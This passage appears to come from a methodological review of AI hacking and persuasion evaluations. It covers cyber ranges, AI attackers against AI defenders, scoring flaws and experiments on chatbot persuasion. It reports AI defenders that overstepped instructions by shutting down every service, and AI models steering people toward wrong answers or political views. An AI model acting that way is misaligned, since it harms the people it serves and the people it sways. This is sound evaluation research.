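p(takeover from outside) = p(getting in) × p(takeover after getting in).

Zero Energy, as AISI ran it, is mainly evidence about the second factor, the chance that an attack succeeds once the model is inside the network. If that chance is close to 100% but a model gets in only 20% of the time (an invented figure), an attack from outside will succeed about 20% of the time. An attacker who has bought a stolen password, or who works for the company, can skip breaking in. Multiplying the two factors works only if the foothold in the second test resembles what a successful outside attacker would have, so AISI would ideally base that foothold on positions that models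 reach in the outside runs.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI says readers should treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can do at least this much. A model that solves a range in every run gets the same score whether it is barely good enough for that range or could solve a much harder one.

AISI says the models might also have done better with bigger budgets, better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep track of its work) or a human steering them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

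Scaffolding can greatly affect how well a model hacks. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tested 18 AI models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap scaffolding then closed the gap. An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have concluded that only one model was dangerous.

The phrase describes the models' ability, not how they would do against real companies. A business with a security team, up-to-date software and a correctly configured router is a stronger opponent than Zero Energy was, so the models would probably succeed less often against it.

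### Why AgentCyberRange produced lower scores

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released AgentCyberRange, a collection of ranges, in June 2026, half a year before AISI announced its Zero Energy results. The best of the six AI systems they tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored 16.1% on one part of the collection and 31.7% on the other.

The first part consists of 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities between them. Of these vulnerabilities, 18 were not publicly known, 56 were known, and the researchers added the other 36. The agent sees each application from the outside, as any visitor would. The second part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, where the agent starts from a single entry point and tries to take over as much as it can.

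AgentCyberRange is probably not harder than Zero Energy, despite these scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The scores differ so much partly because AgentCyberRange gives credit for each vulnerability or machine, while Zero Energy counts only runs that reach the final goal. If GPT-5.5 had taken control of a third of the machines in every AgentCyberRange company network without finishing any network, it would still have scored about 33% on that part.

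AgentCyberRange also gave its agents much less time. It limited each task to two hours, and to 150 actions for web applications or 500 for company networks. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would have been less than half finished after two hours.

Liu and colleagues also made it hard for agents to find the right place to attack. Of the 156 machines, 43 were part of a planned attack route and 113 were decoys. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. They also failed to search systems they had already broken into. One agent took over an internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have opened the next system. In the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

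The researchers confirmed that searching was a large part of the difficulty by giving agents hints. In the most detailed hints, they told the agent which web pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack, or gave it a map of the company network and details of its weaknesses. The best scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The best agent still failed on most targets, so it also had trouble exploiting weaknesses it knew about. This experiment is one of the few in which testers changed a single feature of a range and measured the effect.

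Repeated attempts helped less than one might expect. If GPT-5.5 had the same 31.7% chance on every target in the company networks, and its attempts were independent, then three attempts would beat

1 − (1 − 0.317)³ ≈ 68%

of the targets at least once. The actual figure was 43.9%. GPT-5.5 tended to succeed repeatedly on the same targets and to fail repeatedly on others, so a tester who used the independence formula would have overestimated what a patient attacker could do.

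Two scoring rules also affected the results. The scoring software counts only vulnerabilities on the researchers' list, so agents got no credit for finding other real ones, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular AI image tool. This lowers the score of an agent that does original research, the behaviour that most impressed AISI on Zero Energy. The researchers also excluded 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to attack for safety reasons, which gave it a higher score than counting them as failures would have. Excluding them is sensible for measuring ability, but it would be misleading in a test of the model with its safeguards on.

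A few of the company networks also had a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. The overall score therefore combines results from networks with and without an active defender, and a tester who reuses the collection should report the two separately.

### How RAND's puzzles became easy

The CTFs that Sperisen and colleagues at RAND reused show how quickly a static opponent can become easy. Almost everyone in the original study had failed the harder ones, including technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

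Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, then solved each one within an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program froze.

Besides the models being newer, an agent did work that participants had previously done themselves with a chatbot's advice. Running one of the original study's models, from August 2025, as an agent on the same challenges would show how much each change contributed. If the older model also did well, the original study underestimated what was already possible in 2025, because it tested people using chatbots when attackers could have used agents.

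In the retest, one AI model used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved it time and money. This could happen in real life if an organisation doesn't clean up properly after a break-in. In a test, it means the second model faced a weaker opponent than the first, so testers should restore every machine to its original state between runs. AgentCyberRange's software does this automatically.

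### What a full score establishes

A model that solves a range in every run can reliably beat that network from that starting point, although even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate somewhat below 100%. This can be enough to settle whether the model has reached a threshold. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that GPT-6.2 Astra needs human guidance to get through a network with single sign-on, encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection. Defenders also learn that these measures may not stop such a model if nobody responds to the attack.

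Zero Energy also tests only one narrow goal, recovering an administrator's password. An attacker with that password could do a lot of damage, but the models didn't have to copy the company's research, encrypt its files or keep their access after someone changed the password.

Once a model gets a full score on a range, the range also can't measure further progress, and models now reach full scores quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Builders who spend five months on a range could get more from it by making its features adjustable. They could start with the easiest version, switch on one protection at a time, and see where each model begins to fail.

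No range without active defenders can show whether someone would have stopped the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. A security team would have had more than 14 hours to lock the model out if it set off a clear alert in the first hour, but almost no time if the first clear alert came when it was already an administrator.

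## Testing hacking against defenders who respond

To find out whether a defender would have stopped an attack, a tester has to add one and see what changes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with a paired design: they ran the same AI attacker on the same network with and without an AI defender. If nothing else differs between the runs, the defender explains the difference in the results:

effect of the defender = p(attacker, undefended network, conditions) − p(attacker, defended network, conditions).

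A tester who has only the defended run can't tell whether an attack failed because the defender was good or because the attacker was poor. The time limit, tools and starting position also have to match between the defended and undefended runs, because they affect both results.

The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defenders ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. Stronger attackers exist now, so the success rates are out of date, but anyone who repeats the experiment with newer models will face the same design and scoring problems.

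### One guarded machine or a guarded network

The researchers compared several defences on two networks from MHBench, an open-source platform for building practice networks. The smaller network has two web servers and four databases, and the larger has ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases. Each machine holds one flag, and each run lasted 60 minutes.

| Defence | Flags taken on the 6-machine network | Flags taken on the 30-machine network |
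|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| A defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender with control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

Securing one machine achieved little because the networks contained near-copies of it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server, and the attacker got in through the other, which had the same flaw. On the large network, the attacker had nine other web servers to choose from.

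AI defenders would have looked nearly useless in a test of only the first kind of defence, and unbeatable in a test of only network-wide defence. A single Opus 4.6 defender controlling all 30 machines cost only $1.31 in model fees, while 30 separate defenders cost $63 and did no better.

### Credit for flags the attacker never reached

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score a defence by the share of flags that the attacker failed to take. When a defender guarded one database on the large network, the attacker took 20 of the 30 flags, so the defence scored 33%. But the attacker also took 20 flags when there was no defender. It never reached the part of the network that held the databases and the other ten flags, yet all ten counted towards the defender's score.

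A better measure starts from the undefended run:

share of flags saved = (flags taken without the defender − flags taken with it) ÷ flags taken without the defender.

For the Opus 4.6 defenders on the large network, the two measures give quite different results:

| Guarded machine | Flags taken | Published score | Share of flags saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 18 | 40% | 10% |
| Database | 20 | 33% | 0% |
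| Employee's computer | 21 | 30% | −5% |

The negative figure is probably chance. On the small network, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender, so both measures give 33% for one guarded machine. A tester who used only that network would not notice the problem.

Even the 10% overstates the defenders' success, because the defender on the web server saved two flags only by making the server unreachable. It blocked all incoming traffic before adding any exceptions, which also locked it out.

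The paper's headline claim that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% also leaves out the weaker defences. Against those, the attacker's success rates were 67% (4 of 6 flags) and 60% to 70% (18 to 21 of 30).

### What produced the zeros

The network-wide defenders had administrator access to every machine, while the attacker had to find its own way in. This setup reasonably approximates a company that knows its own network well.

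The defenders were also faster than the attacker. On the small network, they finished securing their machines within 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defenders needed 29 minutes to take its first flag. If both sides started together, the defenders finished about 14 minutes before the attacker would have taken a flag. An attacker that took its first flag in five minutes might have beaten the same defenders.

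The biggest problem is that the defenders secured the large network by blocking incoming traffic to all the machines by default, which made every server unreachable. They had been instructed that keeping the services running was critical. The zeros on that network therefore show only that the attacker couldn't break into servers that nobody else could use either. The defenders used similar blocking rules on the small network, and because the score counted only flags, it would have been the same whether or not customers could still reach the web servers.

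Real companies can rarely lock everything down in a few minutes. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites Microsoft's advice to spend 30 days watching what a new protection would block before letting it block anything, because it may interrupt legitimate work.

The reliability of the zeros is also unclear, because the paper reports one count for each combination of network, defence and defender model but not how many runs produced it. The six flags on the small network aren't independent trials, since one break-in can give access to several machines. All eight combinations with network-wide defence gave zero. If each was a single run and it is reasonable to pool them, the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's chance of taking at least one flag is 0% to 37%.

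### Two professional ranges

The researchers then used two larger ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to governments and armed forces. One simulates a technology company, and the other, a military intelligence exercise, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders had a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start.

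| Range | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
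| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company range, the researchers credit the Opus 4.6 defender with reducing captured machines by 45%, from 11 to 6. But the attacker also took only 6 machines in the first undefended session, in which some workstations crashed. It may be fair to set that session aside, though it shows how much sessions can vary. The defender did seem to slow the attack to about a third of its earlier speed, which would give people at a real company more time to notice it. The attacker still won. The defender had replaced the password of every user account but had left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new user passwords.

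The military results look much better for the defenders, but the attacker had much less time in the defended runs. These lasted less than seven hours, while the undefended attacker needed about 48. The researchers stopped the defended runs only after the attacker had gone a long time without progress. Still, the closest undefended comparison is the first session, in which the attacker took 3 machines in 4 hours 10 minutes. The defended attacker therefore took 0 machines in a period when it might otherwise have taken about 3.

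In the alias2-mini run, the defender put its firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The attacker still failed, because the range already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. Both defenders have the same score, so a tester has to read the logs to find out what stopped the attack.

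The attacker was also noisier than a careful human would be, even though it was told to be stealthy. The researchers therefore think their results overestimate how well the defenders detect attacks.

### Defence that has to keep services running

A defender can always reduce the attacker's success by switching services off, so a test needs to penalise that. Attack-and-defence capture-the-flag (CTF) contests have long done so. Two teams get identical vulnerable machines, and each team repairs its own and attacks the other's, while the organisers check that the services on both machines still work.

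*Cybersecurity AI* covers 23 such matches between AI teams, each 15 minutes long. Every team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, which makes 46 attempts at each role. The table gives the results for each definition of success:

| Outcome | Attempts out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
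| Defender patched, kept services fully available and suffered no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |

Of the 25 defenders that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. They often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login. Of the 11 matches that had a winner, only 3 were won by capturing flags. The other 8 were won by the team whose services had stayed up more.

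The data are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that attack and defence were about equally hard once defenders had to keep services running. The difference between the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' 23.9% has a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +22 percentage points, so either side could have had a sizeable advantage. The comparison also depends on how much each side has to achieve, since gaining initial access is much easier than taking full control, which only one team managed.

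There were no undefended matches either, so nobody can tell how much the defenders reduced the attackers' success. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Hack The Box, the company that hosted the contests, has since closed the platform it used for them, so other researchers can't repeat the matches there.

Any score that penalises downtime weighs keeping a service running against keeping a secret safe. Under the rules in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a team earns 13 points for each round in which a service is reachable, works properly and still holds its flag. It loses 5 points for each round in which the service is down, and gains 100 for capturing an ordinary flag. A team that switches a service off for six rounds therefore ends up 6 × (13 + 5) = 108 points worse off, slightly more than an opponent would gain by capturing the flag. The right weighting would be very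 different for a hospital's patient records than for a restaurant's website.

A badly designed penalty can account for much of a defender's score. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a simulated defence benchmark that deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine restored to a clean state. These deductions made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, a published AI defender. The simulator also deducts points for orders that it discards because the defender's previous action is still running. KEEP normally checks for this, and with the check switched off it lost about 100 more points per episode, almost all of them for restore orders sent to busy agents. Testers should instead deduct points for the disruption that users experience, which requires simulated users or regular service checks.

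*BlueSTAR* (2026) uses a broader measure on live ranges. It combines how far the attacker got, whether the organisation could still do its work and how much damage the defence itself caused, weighted by the organisation's priorities. Testers who use a combined measure like this should also publish its parts, since readers may have different priorities.

### When the network matters more than the attacker

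In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more experiments on the two professional ranges. In each experiment, they told the attacker to imitate one of five known state-backed hacking groups. They tested each imitation against both defender models on both ranges. Each attack lasted about five and a half hours.

The attacker won all ten experiments on the company network and none of the ten on the military network. Neither the hacking group nor the defender model changed who won. The researchers conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, since the military network separates its parts more strictly.

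Ten runs on each network is an improvement on one or two. But there were only two networks, and they differ in both passwords and layout, so more runs on the same pair wouldn't show which feature mattered. Balassone and colleagues found that the most useful thing a defender did was to replace the factory passwords on the security tools before the attack. There were also no undefended runs of the same length. The attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours to take over the military network when it was undefended, so it might have failed in five and a half hours even with nobody defending it.

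Counting only wins and losses also hides how much the defender mattered. On the company network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines from the Opus 4.6 defender and 9.8 from alias2-mini. The number ranged from 2 to 8 with Opus 4.6 defending. Some of that range may come from the different imitations, but it is still a reason not to rely on the single defended session in the earlier study.

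The clean split between the networks depends partly on how the researchers scored two close cases. Under the paper's rule, an attacker wins by gaining control of the whole domain or at least three machines, and a defender may lose at most one. Two machines fall between these limits, and the attacker took two in one experiment on each network. The researchers counted the company network case as a win for the attacker. They counted the military network case as a successful defence because the breach came after the defender's session had ended. Scoring both cases the same way would have produced one exception to the split.

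The defender that detected the attacker fastest, in eight minutes, still lost all 12 machines. Testers should therefore record when the defender contained the attack as well as when it first noticed.

Much of the evidence on AI defenders comes from one group. *Cybersecurity AI* and the two studies on professional ranges share authors at Alias Robotics, which supplies alias2-mini to governments and other defenders. Some of the range studies' co-authors work for CYBER RANGES, which sells the ranges. Both range studies declare no competing interests. Their suggestion that a small model running on a customer's own computers can be a competent defender is good for Alias Robotics' business, so it needs independent replication. The researchers do describe alias2-mini's failures in detail, including locking itself out of the network four hours into an exercise.

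### Human, AI and commercial-software defenders

| Defender | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | High, if the people resemble those at the real targets | High: skilled people for hours or days | Low: people learn, get tired and vary in effort |
| AI agent | Depends on how many of the real targets use one | Low: $1.31 to $63 in model fees per one-hour run with Opus 4.6 | Fairly good with a fixed model and instructions, though runs still vary |
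| Commercial software | High for companies that use the product | Moderate: licences, hours of running time and careful resets | Poor, if the product adapts or its maker updates it |

Human opponents don't put the same pressure on everyone. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes two student contests in which Claude defended a network against a team of human attackers. This reverses the roles in a test of AI hacking, but the problems with human opponents are similar. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifying round and 6th of 9 in a two-day regional final. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the final, the other teams had to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude didn't. Both differences probably helped Claude's ranking, by an unknown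 amount.

Testers who hire people to defend against an AI attacker can reduce this problem by not telling the defenders whether an attack comes from an AI system or a person. Including periods without any attack also helps, because people who know that an attack is under way are unusually alert.

AI defenders are cheaper and more consistent than human ones, but they have odd weaknesses. One of the contest servers displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in, and the fish filled so much of Claude's context window that it lost track of what it was doing. Late in a qualifying round, its status reports turned into mock philosophy, with lines such as "Inaccessibility is the highest form of defense". This behaviour resembles the lockdowns on the 30-machine network, and a score that didn't check whether services still worked would have rewarded both. Models have improved a lot since 2025,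 so testers should check whether current ones still behave this way.

An AI defender stays fixed only if evaluators keep the exact model, because retraining with the same recipe may produce a different one. The CAGE 4 audit found that one of three attempts to retrain a repaired version of KEEP matched the published score, while another fell 125 points short.

One possible defender is commercial security software, which protects many real companies. Prinos and Brush used one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, in a laboratory of eight machines. It detects attacks and can respond without human approval. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated product from their employer, Horizon3.ai. AI agents chose some of Defender's settings between attacks.

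Defender automatically blocked 111 actions in one test attack and 991 in another two days later, although nobody had changed its configuration. Alerts left over from earlier runs made it treat the machines as high-risk and shut down later attacks almost at once, which left several runs nearly empty. The researchers had to clear the alerts between runs. They also switched off Microsoft's cloud-based detection because Microsoft updates it independently, which made the test more repeatable but less like a normal installation.

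They also found that the settings the AI agents chose accounted for less than 2% of all blocks. Defender's own automatic responses accounted for the rest. One rule meant to stop password theft fired mostly on ordinary Windows activity, so even a correct count of blocks wouldn't show how often the defence had stopped the attacker.

A fixed AI defender that has to keep services running is probably the best choice for routine tests of new models. Human teams are worth the money when a decision depends on how a well-staffed organisation would cope. Commercial software makes most sense when the question is about companies that use that product.

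### The objection that results depend on the defenders' skill

In a June 2026 RAND paper, Sperisen and colleagues argued that hacking evaluations need active defenders because AI systems are becoming too capable for tests without them. Their case is stronger now because models have since solved Zero Energy, a test that had no security team.

But the result depends on the defenders' skill, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, and this is a serious objection. If an AI system fails against one security team and succeeds against another, a tester could get the result they want by choosing the team.

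Leaving the defenders out is still an assumption about their skill, and an extreme one, because an undefended range simulates a company where nobody responds for as long as the attack lasts. That describes some companies well, especially at night.

Testers can also measure the defenders' skill by running them against a fixed attack of known difficulty before the real test and reporting how long they took to detect and contain it. Readers can then tell whether an AI system faced experts or beginners. An AI defender kept unchanged between tests can also serve as a reference opponent. Ideally, it should be a model with open weights, because a company may withdraw a model it hosts.

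Evaluators can save effort by recording one undefended attack, with all its alerts, and showing the recording to several security teams instead of repeating the whole attack for each. Each team says when it would have stepped in and what it would have done. Comparing their answers gives an idea of how much the result depends on the team. The recording can't show how the attacker would have reacted to being interrupted, so this method works best for estimating how soon the first response would have come.

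These tests can measure an AI's success rate only against particular defenders with known skills, not against defended networks in general. That rate is still more useful for judging the risk to a well-staffed company than one measured without defenders.

### Settings to fix before the test

Two testers could use the same attacker, network and defender and still get opposite results by giving the defender different powers. They should fix at least five settings before the first run and keep them the same for every attacker they want to compare:

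- What the defender can access. Guarding one machine and controlling all of them gave 4 flags and 0 flags on the same small network. The defender's instructions and passwords should also be on a computer that the attacker can't reach. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, the attacker found them on a shared machine and used the passwords to get around the defences.
- What the defender knows. A complete map and a list of passwords suit a well-organised company. For a less organised one, the tester could leave some machines off the map. The defender shouldn't know which attack is coming.
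- How much of a head start the defender gets. Thirty minutes suits an organisation that has had a warning. In an assumed-compromise test, where the attacker is already inside, the defender should usually start later than the attacker. Balassone and colleagues didn't test that case.
- Which services have to stay up. The tester should decide what counts as working, check it every minute or so with simulated users, and report downtime next to the attacker's success rate. If the defender takes down an essential service for longer than an agreed limit, the run shouldn't count as a successful defence.
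- What the defender may do without permission. Blocking one address is a routine step, while disconnecting a payment system may need a manager's approval. A tester can simulate this by delaying the most disruptive actions, for example by 20 minutes during the day and two hours at night.

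## Testing persuasion by choosing the audience

The opponent in a persuasion test is the audience. Calling an audience "sceptical" is as vague as calling a network "hardened" unless the tester explains what makes it sceptical. People may resist a message because they already disagree, know a lot about the subject, expect a sales pitch, stand to lose money if they are wrong, or have heard the other side. A tester can vary these factors one at a time while keeping the AI system, its instructions and the length of the conversation the same.

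| Part of scepticism | How to vary it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior opinion | Recruit supporters, undecided people and opponents | Nobody can assign opinions at random, so the groups also differ in other ways |
| Knowledge of the subject | Give a random half of the participants a briefing first | The briefing may itself change opinions |
| A warning or AI label | Show it to a random half | People may overlook it, or already know what it tells them |
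| A reward for being right | Pay a random half for correct answers | This needs questions with checkable answers |
| The other side | Let a random half also hear an opposing argument | The order may matter |

In most persuasion experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the message, and researchers compare the change with a control group's to get an average shift in points. To get a success rate, the tester has to define success, for example as an opponent becoming a supporter. A success rate also needs a control group, because survey answers are noisy and some people will switch sides after any conversation.

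### Reweighting a sample

Suppose that a message moves undecided people by 12 points and committed people by 2. (These numbers are invented.) In a sample that is 80% undecided, the average shift is

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points.

In a population that is only 20% undecided, it would be

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points.

A tester who reported the sample's average as the message's effect on the population would overstate that effect by a factor of 2.5. In the second calculation, called reweighting, the tester measures the effect in each group separately, then averages the effects, weighted by each group's share of the population.

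Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the sample has 800 undecided and 200 committed people, and responses vary equally within both groups, the reweighted average is only as precise as one from

1 ÷ (0.2²/800 + 0.8²/200) ≈ 308

people recruited in the right proportions. With only 20 committed people in a sample of 1,000, the equivalent number is about 31. It is better to recruit enough people from the important groups at the start.

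More participants won't help if the tester weights by the wrong trait. If the message persuades only undecided people who know little about the subject, and the population's undecided people are unusually well informed, weighting by opinion alone will give too high a figure. The tester would need to weight by combinations of opinion and knowledge.

Reweighting also assumes that undecided people in the sample react like undecided people elsewhere. This is doubtful when the participants are volunteers paid to discuss politics. It is even more doubtful when the result has to apply to another country, because reweighting a British sample cannot make it represent people in India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier research for focusing on public policy and on samples from the US and UK.

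A tester can also get an undecided audience unintentionally, by choosing topics that few people have thought about. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) chose little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. AI-written messages moved participants' opinions by 9.74 points on average. Choosing these policies was sensible for a study of whether labels reduce persuasion, because the messages had to persuade people for there to be an effect to reduce. But the result is weak evidence of how much such messages would change opinions on abortion or immigration.

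### Supporters and opponents

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that people who disagree with a message can be easier to persuade than the average person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

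Part of the reason may be that opponents have more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. People may also disagree without being committed to their view. For example, a person may rate a housing policy at 30 without having thought much about it. Testers should therefore ask how strongly people hold their opinion, as well as which side they are on.

People probably hold firmer opinions about famous politicians than about most policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in three countries' elections. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Gizmodo, and Scientific American reports about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

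| Country | Election | Shift among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | Almost 4 points (Trump supporters, towards Harris) |
| Canada and Poland | 2025 | Up to 10 points |

The shifts come from The Star's *Studies* (2025). Chatbots also strengthened the views of people who already favoured their candidate, but only slightly. American voters may have moved less because they had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. The experiments can't confirm this, because the countries also differed in their candidates and election dates. A tester could check by comparing well-known and little-known candidates within one country.

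An AI's lead over human persuaders also depends on the listener's prior opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of people, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI's lead over human persuaders in general was 8.7 points among listeners who initially leaned against the proposal (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who leaned towards it (at the 75th).

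Knowledge mattered less, with the AI leading by 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 among better informed ones. These figures compare two persuaders, so they don't measure how much knowledge protects people from AI. The researchers also measured knowledge instead of varying it, and people who know a lot about an issue probably differ in other ways, such as having firmer opinions.

Two tests with identical audiences can still give different results if the conversations differ. The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, and the AI's lead over them was 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, the lead disappeared. This may help explain why *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive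 Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Differences in the model, the conversation's design and the subject area together explained about 82% of the variation between the studies it combined.

### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Several experiments have tested whether this sort of information makes an audience harder to persuade.

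Gallegos and colleagues told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot with either no label, an AI label, or an AI label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, after warning some of them that it was biased against their party. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a test of conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, in which some participants were told that the AI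 would try to persuade them.

| Study | What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote this | None detected (95% interval for the difference: −1.7 to +2.0 points) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | None detected (13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI, and here are its instructions | Cut by about half, to 6.3 points |
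| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI is biased against your party | Cut by 28% |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to persuade you | None detected (about 2 points lower, with wide uncertainty) |

The label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may have failed because at least 98% of participants knew without it that they had been talking to a chatbot. That doesn't explain the result in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where only 31% of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message. Learning the writer's goal seems to matter more than learning that the writer is an AI.

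An earlier experiment, described in the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), did find that people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label than when identical arguments carried a human one. But people's ratings of an argument don't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds, as Gallegos and colleagues point out. A tester should measure the change in opinion directly.

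*Just the Facts* may disagree with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr less than it appears to about whether revealing persuasive intent helps. The conspiracy conversations reduced belief by roughly 11 points without the warning, so halving the effect would have removed about 5.5 points. That is within the study's 95% interval, which extends to a reduction of 6.1 points. The warnings also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so their experiment can't show which part made people wary. An experiment that revealed one part at a time could separate the effects of each.

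DiGiuseppe and Robison's results also show why the definition of success matters. The strongest warning cut the average change in belief by 28%, but it cut the share of people who completely abandoned a strongly held misconception by 36%, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning therefore looks more protective if success means a complete change of mind. Warned participants stayed engaged in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

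### Audiences who lose something by being wrong

Survey participants usually lose nothing by agreeing with a chatbot. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Other researchers cite this study as Schoenegger and colleagues, after an earlier order of authors. Some participants took the quiz alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

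| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, participants chose that answer 45.7% of the time. This overstates how often Claude deceived people, because participants who took the quiz alone got nearly 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's arguments added about 15 percentage points.

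The quiz offered every participant a reward for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reward protected them. A tester could find out by paying half the participants a flat fee instead. The rules also banned web searches and AI tools, which removed an obvious defence that people have at home. But participants knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful, which many real audiences don't know.

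Other studies put a small amount of money at stake on a choice instead of a belief. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive, and could later swap it for $1. When a shopping assistant was free to promote sponsored books in any way, 61.2% of participants picked one, well above the rates when the sponsored books merely appeared among the options. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity after a conversation. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

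Opinion surveys can't simply replace tests of behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured petition signing and donations alongside opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Persuading someone to part with one pound is also very different from persuading them to part with their savings.

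### Phishing and scams

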